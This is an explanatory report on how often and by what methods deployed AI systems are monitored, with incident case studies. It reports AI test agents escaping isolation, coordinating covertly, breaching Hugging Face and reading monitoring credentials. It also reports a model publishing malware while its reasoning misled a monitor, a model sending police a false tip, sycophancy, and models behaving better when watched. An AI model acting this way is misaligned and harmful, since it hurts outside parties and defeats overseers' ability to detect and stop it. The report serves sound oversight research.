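The fault would be harder to detect in a small office with 100 claims a day. The office averages eight returns a day and its upper limit is about 16, but the fault raises the average only to 12 or 13, so it might wait a week or two for an alert. If it compared weekly totals instead, it would probably detect the fault in the first week.

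The choice of statistic matters too. The population stability index, which lenders have long used to check credit-scoring models, compares the whole distribution of results before and after:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

| Queue | Before | After | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay now | 60% | 57.5% | 0.001 |
| Send to a caseworker | 32% | 30% | 0.001 |
| Return as incomplete | 8% | 12.5% | 0.020 |

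The total is about 0.02. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 means no important change, so an agency that relied on this index would get no alert, even though returned claims had risen by more than half. The index measures the size of a shift across all the queues, while the limits around 80 test whether chance could explain the rise in one queue.

Drift statistics detect change, which isn't the same as failure. A new benefit could bring in different claims and set off an alert while the model still works correctly. Conversely, if the update also made the model stop returning claims that were incomplete, the two errors could cancel out and leave the daily total at 80. False alarms also increase with the number of measures an agency tracks. Limits of three standard deviations produce a false alarm on about 0.3 per cent of days for one measure, so an agency with 200 measures would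 get one roughly every two days.

### Rerunning the same test claims

The agency could avoid some of this ambiguity by running the same 200 prepared claims, with known correct answers, through the live system every night. Any change in the results must then come from the system or from chance.

Suppose the model sorted 190 of the 200 claims correctly in February and 180 tonight. To judge whether the drop is bad luck, the agency should look at the claims whose result changed. Say 14 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. If the model were no better or worse than before, each of those 18 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3 per cent of the time.

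That is suspicious but not conclusive, since a nightly test will produce a similar result about once a month by chance. The agency could run the test again the same evening. It could also look at the 14 new errors, and if 11 of them involve handwritten letters, the cause is fairly obvious. Rao and colleagues point out that an AI agent given the same task twice may produce different results, so the agency should first run the test several times on an unchanged system to learn how many answers normally change.

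Fixed tests cover only the situations their designers thought to include, and a model may detect that they are tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines them with monitoring of live use and with adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

### What practitioners told NIST

The broadest survey of these difficulties is NIST AI 800-4, the March 2026 report in which Rao and colleagues set out their six categories of monitoring. In April and May 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held workshops with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from its AI consortium. (These figures add up to 216, but the report gives the total as over 250.) Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme, along with excerpts from published papers.

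Workshop participants discussed human factors more, and security less, than the papers did. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected how people and AI systems work together. The survey records what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how often each problem occurs or test any remedy. Its literature search ended in June 2025, before the current generation of AI agents.

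Fragmented logs were one of the main problems. In the claims example, the agency knows which queue each claim went to, the vendor knows when the model changed, and the AI company has the text of the requests. Nobody has all three, and an investigator might need weeks and a lawyer's help to combine them. Monitoring is harder still when many agents work together, because communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same moment.

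A second gap is the lack of ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of the right answer. The agency has correct answers for the nightly test claims but not for real ones. It may not learn that it wrongly returned a claim until the claimant wins an appeal months later, and many claimants never appeal. The random sample in step 3 helps, but it takes up a caseworker's time. Participants also wanted to know how to set a baseline for normal performance, and how far a system should depart from it before anyone has to act.

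Organisations share little of what they learn. If another agency noticed the fault with handwritten letters in February, it might have had no obvious place to report it. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria, and participants complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. One participant did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Companies have few incentives to publicise their failures. Even a willing company may have logs containing personal data that it cannot legally share without consent.

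Participants also had not settled how often to monitor. They asked whether to do it on a fixed schedule or in response to particular events, and what should trigger a new evaluation. They were also unsure how incident records could capture a harm spread thinly across thousands of people, none of whom could detect it from their own case. For example, a model that delays every claim from one region by two days might never prompt a complaint.

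### Ten thousand false alerts a day

Suppose that people have 10 million conversations a day with an AI assistant, and that 100 of them are harmful. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags just 0.1 per cent of the rest:

- true alerts: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- false alerts: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one alert in 100 points to a harmful conversation, because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each alert, reviewing a day's alerts takes about 500 hours, which is a full day's work for more than 60 people.

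The monitor still helps reviewers find far more harmful conversations than random sampling would. Reviewers who read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations a day would find a harmful one about once every ten days, whereas the alerts contain 90 a day. But few companies would want to pay for that much reading, and reviewers who have dismissed 99 alerts in a row may well dismiss the next one even if it is harmful.

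The company could raise the threshold for an alert or pass the alerts to a second monitor. The rates behind the second and third rows are also invented:

| Arrangement | True alerts | False alerts | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original monitor | 90 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Higher threshold: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 60 | 1,000 | 40 |
| Second monitor: keeps 90% of true alerts, dismisses 99% of false ones | 81 | 100 | 19 |

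The second monitor makes the work manageable, which is a good reason to build monitors in layers. However, the last row holds only if the second monitor can detect the first one's mistakes. If both monitors wrongly flag crime novels and security training exercises, thousands of false alerts could remain.

The same monitor's alerts would be much more reliable for a more common problem. If 10,000 of the 10 million conversations were requests for spam, it would raise 9,000 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so nearly half the alerts would be real. A buyer told that a monitor has "90 per cent detection and 0.1 per cent false positives" therefore also needs to know how rare the target is.

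A monitor's misses are harder to count than its false alerts. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations that the monitor did not flag, and find no harm in any of them. With 95 per cent confidence, the rate of missed harm is then below about 3 in 10,000. If there are 10 million such conversations a day, up to 3,000 of them could still be harmful, so this sample can't show whether the monitor catches nearly all harmful conversations or almost none.

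The 90 per cent figure would have to come from planted cases. If the company plants 100 harmful conversations and the monitor flags 90, its detection rate for conversations like these is probably between 82 and 95 per cent. Real attackers may behave in ways that the staff who wrote the planted cases did not anticipate.

### How far network monitoring is a guide

The scanners behind CDM, the federal monitoring programme, had a more clearly defined task. A scanner identifies the programs on a computer, checks their versions against a public catalogue of known flaws, and compares the computer's settings with a required list. Its findings can be wrong or incomplete, but people rarely disagree about whether a patch is missing.

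No public catalogue has an entry for "returns claims with handwritten letters". The agency and its vendor could dispute whether this is a fault, since the vendor might argue that a claim with unreadable evidence really is incomplete. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of NIST AI 800-4, notes that monitoring digital systems is not new, but that AI systems are harder to monitor because they vary and behave unpredictably.

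| | Network scanner | AI monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the system with | Known flaws and required settings | Written policies, labelled examples, past behaviour |
| Typical finding | "This program lacks a patch" | "This answer may be harmful" |
| Same check repeated | Usually gives the same result | May give a different result |
| Repair | Install the patch or change the setting | Retrain, filter or restrict the model, perhaps changing other behaviour |

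A few AI checks work like a scanner. Anthropic compares digital fingerprints of images that users upload with databases of known child sexual abuse material. This method can't recognise an image that isn't in the databases, much as EINSTEIN's signatures couldn't recognise a new attack.

The closest federal parallel to AI monitoring is probably the State Department's "Big Yellow Taxi" alert, which compared mailbox access with its normal pattern. Anthropic applies the same principle by looking for unusual spikes in an account's activity. State's analysts needed years of experience with their own system to use this method well, but AI companies replace their models every few months, so the normal pattern keeps changing.

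AI monitors also have to watch systems that may behave better when they detect monitoring. A UK AI Security Institute study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that frontier models are generally becoming harder to monitor.

An organisation with an incomplete list of its AI systems will get misleadingly good figures, as federal agencies did with incomplete lists of their computers. Participants in the NIST workshops described staff who use AI through personal accounts even where their employer provides an approved tool. An agency that tracks errors in its claims model might not know that caseworkers paste difficult claims into a chatbot on their phones. Workshop participants also asked when an AI feature inside ordinary commercial software needs its own monitoring.

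Access to logs matters at least as much for AI as it did in the Exchange Online breach, when the Commerce Department lacked the records it needed. An organisation may need old logs for a search that nobody had thought of when the logs were made. For example, an AI company that develops a new misuse classifier in May can run it on April's conversations only if the company still has them.

Someone also has to be responsible for each alert. One workshop participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" At the benefits agency, the claims manager can stop using the model's "return" queue, but only the vendor can undo the update. If an alert goes only to the vendor's engineers, they might fix the model but leave the wrongly returned claims uncorrected. The agency and vendor would need to agree beforehand on who investigates, how quickly, and who may switch the model off.

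### Who keeps the conversations?

A monitor can find patterns across requests only if someone keeps the requests. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, had bought AI services with zero data retention, under which the provider analyses each prompt and answer and then discards them. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic instead required 30 days of storage for business use of its most capable models.

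Anthropic says its staff cannot normally read these conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may read one in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it, and a log they can't alter records each access. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, the company acknowledged that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

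OpenAI proposed a different solution that month, called Private Safety Processing. It looks for patterns across related conversations and sends the company a narrowly defined safety signal, without the prompts or answers behind it. Customers can keep the data on infrastructure they control, or let OpenAI store it encrypted with keys the customer controls.

Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers on a similar arrangement and announced it in September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can store conversations in its own cloud account, under its own keys. Automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or signs of stolen customer credentials, and send any alerts to the customer.

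The service entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an alert arrives as a "Safety Case" that contains neither prompts nor answers. The customer's security team presumably has to look up the conversations in its own storage. When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a Google-managed service, the cloud provider, not Anthropic, runs the safeguards.

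This arrangement moves the work of reviewing alerts to the customer, along with the data. Help Net Security told security managers at regulated firms, in *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". A bank's own employees may be better reviewers than Anthropic's, since they can legally read confidential files and would know if an alarming request came from an authorised security test. But a bank could neglect its alerts, and no one at Anthropic would have read the conversations. If the customer itself is misusing the model, sending it the alert achieves little, although automatic checks on single requests remain in place.

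Anthropic let eligible customers use its Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 models with zero data retention until the new system was ready. The company had argued that checking each request separately was not enough to detect the most sophisticated misuse, so by its own reasoning it accepted a temporary gap in monitoring for these customers.

Customers are also limited by the data they can see. A business that rents a model can store its own prompts and answers and have its staff review them, as Anthropic advises, but it usually can't see the model's internal signals or training data. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise where teams tried to find a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. A provider might also detect the same fault at dozens of customers, while each customer sees only its own traffic and attributes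 the fault to chance.

### Models on a customer's own computers

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the model. The developer normally receives no telemetry from these copies and can't switch them off. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Participants in the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

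Monitoring can become easier, however, for the organisation that runs the model. If the benefits agency ran an open-weight model on its own servers, it could log every request in full, keep the logs as long as the law allowed, and share them with an auditor without asking a vendor. The model would also change only when the agency changed it, so the surprise update in March would not have happened. But the agency would have to build its own monitoring and hire experts to run it, and workshop participants already found such experts hard to recruit.

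## What has monitoring of AI systems caught, and how quickly?

Developers have found some failures of their AI systems within days and others only after months. When a released product got worse, users usually complained before the developer knew the cause. During testing there are no customers to report problems, and in 2026 several serious failures in tests continued or went unnoticed because staff had not read the logs or had not acted on early warnings.

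The table compares seven cases from 2025 and 2026. Most of the dates come from the developers. "In use" means customers had access to the system, and "testing" means the developer was running it in evaluations.

| Case | Start | Discovery | How it came to light | Detection delay | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: flattering GPT-4o (in use) | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | User feedback and internal signals | About 3 days | Return to the old version from 28 April |
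| Anthropic: three faults in Claude (in use) | 5 August 2025 | Early September | User complaints | About 4 weeks for the first fault | Fixes between 2 and 18 September |
| Anthropic: espionage campaign using Claude (in use) | Not given | Mid-September 2025 | Anthropic's monitoring | Unknown | Account bans over ten days; better classifiers |
| Anthropic: three faults in Claude Code (in use) | 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026 | March and April | User complaints | At most 34, 15 and 4 days | Fixes on 7, 10 and 20 April |
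| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in (testing) | 8 July 2026, with signs from May | 19 July | Security alert | 11 days, or about 8 weeks from the first signs | Tighter isolation, more monitoring |
| Anthropic: four break-ins (testing) | January 2026 for the earliest known | July and August | Searches of old transcripts | About 7 months for the earliest | Live blocking, rules for testing partners |
| Anthropic: false police tip (testing) | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | Test logs | 72 days | No live internet in internal evaluations |

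### Good ratings for a bad update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

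Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. These users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, but some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

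OpenAI had plenty of data, but no test before release tracked sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. User ratings were a poor substitute, since people may approve of an answer because it flatters them. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to train the update. A model trained partly to earn good ratings will probably do well in a test based on ratings, even if its answers have become worse.

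OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

The bad version was in general use for about five days, so an auditor visiting on a random day of the year would have had roughly a 1 in 70 chance of seeing it. But an auditor who examined the release process beforehand could have noticed that OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no test for it. OpenAI has since said it will add such tests and let such problems block a release.

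### Complaints came before the diagnosis

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude, which made some of its answers worse in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. The other two followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the first fault much more common. At its worst, on 31 August, that fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

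Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the routine change. It opened a public incident in early September and deployed the first fixes between 2 and 4 September. In the incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped staff isolate the faults.

Anthropic's regular tests had missed the decline. The company says this was partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An overall average can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose that 5 per cent of answers are normally poor, and that the figure on the wrong servers is 25 per cent. The overall share of poor answers would then be:

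- with 0.8 per cent of requests misdirected: 0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 25% ≈ 5.2%
- with 16 per cent misdirected: 0.84 × 5% + 0.16 × 25% = 8.2%

The average would barely move for more than three weeks, even though the affected users were getting five times as many poor answers. A comparison between servers would show the difference much sooner. The real fault was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. Some users therefore had persistent trouble while others had none, which made the complaints look contradictory.

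Privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations that contained evidence of the problem but that users had not submitted as feedback.

Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), was more struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which are automatic checks on individual pieces of code.

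Six months later, users again noticed a decline first, this time in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes:

1. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning that the tool did by default, to make it faster.
2. On 26 March, a bug made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
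3. On 16 April, a new instruction to keep answers short made its programming worse.

Anthropic made the first change deliberately but misjudged the trade-off, so the 34 days before it reversed the change mostly reflect how long the company took to change its mind. The bug is a better test of detection. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated experiment and a display change made it hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

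Weeks of testing had revealed no problem with the third change. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a drop of 3 per cent, and Anthropic reversed the change. The delay arose because nobody had run that existing test before the release.

All three changes were in the software around the model, and developers who used the model directly were unaffected. Continuous tests of the model alone would have missed them. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the same version as customers. A yearly reviewer might have suggested that earlier, but a yearly test of the product would probably have missed the two later faults because they were so brief.

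LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) says that Anthropic "silently" degraded Claude Code for seven weeks before explaining why. "Silently" is too harsh for the first change, which Anthropic announced inside the product. But users who hit the bug got no notice, and many may have blamed themselves.

### An espionage campaign without a start date

Anthropic's clearest publicly documented monitoring success came in mid-September 2025, when it detected suspicious use of Claude Code. Over the next ten days, its investigators mapped an espionage campaign that they attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a handful. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

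Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who hid their purpose well enough to start the campaign, but whose sustained activity eventually triggered detection. User reports could not have exposed them, because the users were the attackers. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, at several per second. A smaller or slower operation might have lasted longer.

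We can't say whether the detection was fast, because Anthropic doesn't say when the attack began. The ten days it reports are the length of its investigation, counted from discovery.

A yearly audit would have been very unlikely to catch the campaign in progress. It might have found the gap that let the campaign begin, if the auditors had simulated an attacker who disguised their purpose. Afterwards Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing methods for earlier detection of attacks run largely by AI.

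### OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in isolated virtual computers and reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. Some agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

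The detection delay depends heavily on which event we count as the start. These dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

| Start of the clock | End of the clock | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents have gained forbidden internet access | Around the same time: an internal team sees an instance | Days at most |
| 26 June: agents take control of a shared software service | 27 June: an alert leads staff to the test | 1 day |
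| 8 July: agents reach the internet again after repairs | 19 July: a new alert starts an investigation | 11 days |
| 11 July: agents compromise Hugging Face's systems | 20 July: OpenAI links the break-in to its own test | 9 days |
| 26 May | 20 July | 55 days |

In June, people able to act found the problem within a day, but it continued. Staff traced the alert to agents that were using the shared service to leave messages for one another and to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

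The agents' heavy use of the service caused an outage on 4 July. After another alert the next day, staff took the service offline, cancelled the agents' access and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had internet access again the next day. OpenAI had repaired parts of the software but had not dealt with the agents' behaviour that had exposed the weaknesses.

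Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in but not whose it was, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems, which the agents had also entered. If the agents had not entered those systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect them to the break-in at Hugging Face.

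The agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A monitoring tool can itself become a security weakness, as the compromised SolarWinds product did.

OpenAI had even earlier evidence in its training records. When it searched them after the incident, it found that attempts to probe the training environment and unauthorised communication between agents had both increased during training that contributed to the main model. But it had tuned the monitoring software for this search using what it learned from the investigation, so the results don't show whether the same software would have flagged the behaviour in May.

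A yearly auditor could not have listed the software flaws that the agents found, because they were still unknown. But an auditor could have asked why supposedly isolated computers shared a service that could reach the internet, or who had the authority to stop a test after an alert. Both arrangements were ongoing, so the timing of the audit would have mattered less than it did for the brief GPT-4o update.

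OpenAI has since quarantined the research model, tightened isolation and restrictions on internet access, put more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning, and begun centralising its response to incidents.

### Anthropic searches its old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Nine days later, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

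Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did in a test. This first search missed the fourth incident, which dated from January and came to light in August. Anthropic then searched far more widely, in two stages:

1. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9 per cent).
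2. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts.

The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly strong evidence that there are not many similar undetected break-ins, but it depends on the first stage recognising internet access and on Claude correctly judging the behaviour of other Claude models.

Each test run behind the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours. A person or program watching live might have stopped them, but the January case went undiscovered for about seven months. The transcripts existed throughout, and Anthropic began its search only after another company announced a similar problem.

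Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had announced in July:

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that block actions | Caught this kind of behaviour reliably |
| Misuse classifiers from the released model Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code | Would have blocked two of the three |
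| New monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the most serious one |

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite clear evidence that the internet was real. The reasoning monitor accepted this description and so detected no real harm. A monitor that relies on the model's account has some of the weakness of an auditor who relies on what the company says.

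Anthropic already knew about these cases when it chose and tested the monitors, so the results are good evidence that the tools can recognise those incidents but weaker evidence about whether they would catch new ones.

A periodic audit might have caught the problem earlier. All four incidents happened in tests from the same partner, and the earliest took place half a year before the July search. An auditor who tried to open an outside website from the test environment would probably have found the open connection in minutes, if it was still there on the day of the visit. Reading the instructions alone would not have revealed it, because according to them the model had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's response, which included better monitoring and new requirements for testing partners.

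The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. During its tests, Mythos 5 exceeded its permitted scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose, so a check for accidental connections would not have helped. Such connections were the institute's standard practice, which it has since ended.

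### The tip that two organisations overlooked

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page had a form for witnesses, and the model claimed to have seen someone matching the culprit's description, although the page contained no description.

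The police website recorded the false tip that Claude submitted, but the notification email went to spam. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). By then, both organisations had held a record of it for 72 days without noticing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, which was 81 days after it was submitted. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

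The harm was small, largely because nobody at the police department had read the emailed tip. If a detective had read it, the police might have discovered the problem much sooner, but they might also have spent time on an invented witness.

This is one case where reading a document could have helped. Anthropic's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out, they did not rule out submitting forms. A careful reviewer might have asked about contact forms before the test began, though the omission is much easier to see with hindsight.

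Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip on 9 October, along with other actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and notified each agency. It also turned off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

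### The failures that nobody publishes

Like the famous federal breaches, these cases are a selected sample, so we cannot use them to estimate how quickly AI failures are usually discovered. Companies also choose what to disclose, and METR saw examples of monitoring problems that Anthropic had left out of its public risk report.

Published cases could be misleading about how quickly monitoring catches failures. Suppose a developer has 100 failures in a year. It repairs 60 within a day without disclosing them, finds another ten after two months and publishes reports on those, and never discovers the remaining 30. Anyone reading the reports would think that detection normally takes two months, when the developer actually caught most failures within a day and missed 30 entirely.

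Data for recent years is also biased toward short delays. A failure that began in January 2026 and takes two years to discover can't appear in any report before 2028. The known delays for 2026 are therefore all shorter than a year, and the average will probably rise as failures that took longer to discover are reported.

The misuse cases that companies publish are an even more selective sample. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks. It includes only cases that Anthropic disrupted, so it is useful evidence of what the company's monitoring can catch, but not of what share of misuse it catches.

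Five of the seven cases in the table come from Anthropic, but that may be only because it publishes more. The number of known incidents also depends heavily on whether anyone looks for them. Anthropic's search in July added three older break-ins to the record within nine days of OpenAI's announcement.

Searching a whole archive avoids part of this problem, because the developer can also report how much of the material it searched contained no failures. But the result covers only the kind of failure the developer searched for. For example, Anthropic published its search of 481 million transcripts for break-ins on 9 September, and found the false police tip 19 days later.

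## How often should an AI system be checked, and by which method?

Cheap automated tests are worth running daily and whenever the model changes, while expensive reviews by people make more sense once or twice a year, for arrangements that change slowly, such as who may switch a system off. No experiment has compared complete schedules of this kind for AI. The argument for them rests partly on simple arithmetic about delays in finding problems, and partly on air pollution research that measured what happens on days without a check.

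### Eleven months or three weeks

Suppose that a failure starts on a random day and continues until someone finds it. A check takes place every T days, and each check has the same chance r of finding the failure, whatever happened at earlier checks. The finding then takes L days to reach someone able to act. The average detection delay is the sum of three waits:

- The next check is T/2 days away on average.
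- Checks miss the failure (1 − r)/r times on average before one finds it, and each miss costs another T days.
- Reporting takes L days.

average delay = T/2 + T(1 − r)/r + L

Here are two invented cases, in days:

| | Yearly review | Daily monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Interval (T) | 365 | 1 |
| Chance that one check finds the failure (r) | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Wait for the first check | 182.5 | 0.5 |
| Extra wait because of missed checks | 91.25 | 19 |
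| Reporting time (L) | 60 | 3 |
| Average delay | about 334 | 22.5 |

A single run of the daily monitor is one-sixteenth as likely to find the failure as the yearly review, but the monitor finds it about 15 times sooner.

More frequent reviews help less if reports remain slow. With reports taking 60 days, the average delay would be about 128 days for a quarterly review and 65 for a weekly one. If a quarterly review's findings reached the claims manager within five days, the average delay would be 73 days, compared with about 83 for a monthly review that takes two months to report.

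The weakest assumption for monitoring is that each check is independent of the last. This is reasonable if the benefits agency tests a new random sample of claims every night. But a success rate of 5 per cent could also mean that the monitor finds one failure in 20 on the first night and never finds the other 19. For example, if the agency doesn't record what kind of evidence is attached to a claim, the monitor will miss faults tied to particular kinds of evidence every night.

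Failures also don't always start at random times. If the vendor holds back its updates until just after the October audit, the wait for the next audit is almost a year instead of half a year. Some failures end before anyone checks. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, lasted about five days.

### Failures that neither check can see

The formula applies only to failures within a check's coverage. Suppose that the yearly review can see 70 per cent of possible failures and the monitor 40 per cent, and that a failure visible to one is no more or less likely to be visible to the other. The share that escapes both is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, or 18 per cent:

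| Failures visible to | Share | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 28% | About 3 weeks |
| The monitor only | 12% | About 3 weeks |
| The review only | 42% | About 11 months |
| Neither | 18% | Until someone complains or finds it by chance |

Suppose that when the checks miss a failure, complaints expose it after two years on average. The average delay in finding a failure is then about 453 days with the review alone, 447 days with the monitor alone, and 281 days with both. The first two averages are close because the monitor finds failures faster than the review but misses more of them.

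The 18 per cent is probably optimistic, since reviews and monitoring both tend to cover activity that is already recorded. If the review covers everything that the monitor does, 30 per cent of failures escape both. The agency's auditor would therefore gain little by recounting returned claims, which the monitor counts every day, and would do better to ask caseworkers whether they paste difficult claims into a private chatbot.

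### How long an audit result lasts

Facchini's start-up experiment, in which one model's biases changed within a year, also covered the models that replaced retired ones. Over 13 months, Facchini sent 248,400 requests to models from five providers. Each run paired one business pitch with 216 founder profiles and sent each pairing to a model 25 times. In all 16 runs on the original pitch, the models gave more money to founders who had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua than to founders from less prestigious universities.

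The direction of this preference survived every change of model, but its size and form did not. For the one model still available under its 2025 name, GPT-4.1, the advantage of an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage for French names fell from 0.30 to zero. (The evidence for change is stronger for the overall pattern than for either figure.)

When DeepSeek's newer model replaced the old one, the preference largely moved from one decision to another:

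| Elite founders' advantage | DeepSeek, 2025 | Its successor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of receiving any money | 7 percentage points | 33 percentage points |
| Amount, among founders who received some | €30,435 | €9,403 |

An auditor who repeated only the second measurement would have reported a large improvement. Facchini tested the old and new models on the same day for OpenAI but not for DeepSeek, so the DeepSeek figures combine the effect of replacing the model with that of any other changes over the year. An investment fund that used DeepSeek throughout would still have been exposed to both.

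Providers decide when such changes happen. Facchini examined documents from six companies and found promised notice periods from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral both promised six months for generally available models but gave three months' notice for the models in the study. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, but a customer who looked only at the model's answers would not have known. None of the public contracts guaranteed that a model would stay the same, though large customers may have negotiated better terms.

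Facchini suggests four routines for organisations that deploy these models:

1. Use a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one, and record which model answered each request.
2. Treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the model's technical fingerprint as a reason for a new audit.
3. Test the decision itself as well as the amount, since bias can move from one to the other.
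4. Keep the test's exact prompt, version and scoring rules, so that a change in the test doesn't look like a change in the model.

With the second routine, the benefits agency might have retested its system in March if the vendor had announced the update. A system that uses a fixed version still needs regular tests. Anthropic, for example, promises that its fixed versions will not change, but the promise doesn't cover the servers, routing, safety filters and default settings around them.

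### What NIST's proof establishes

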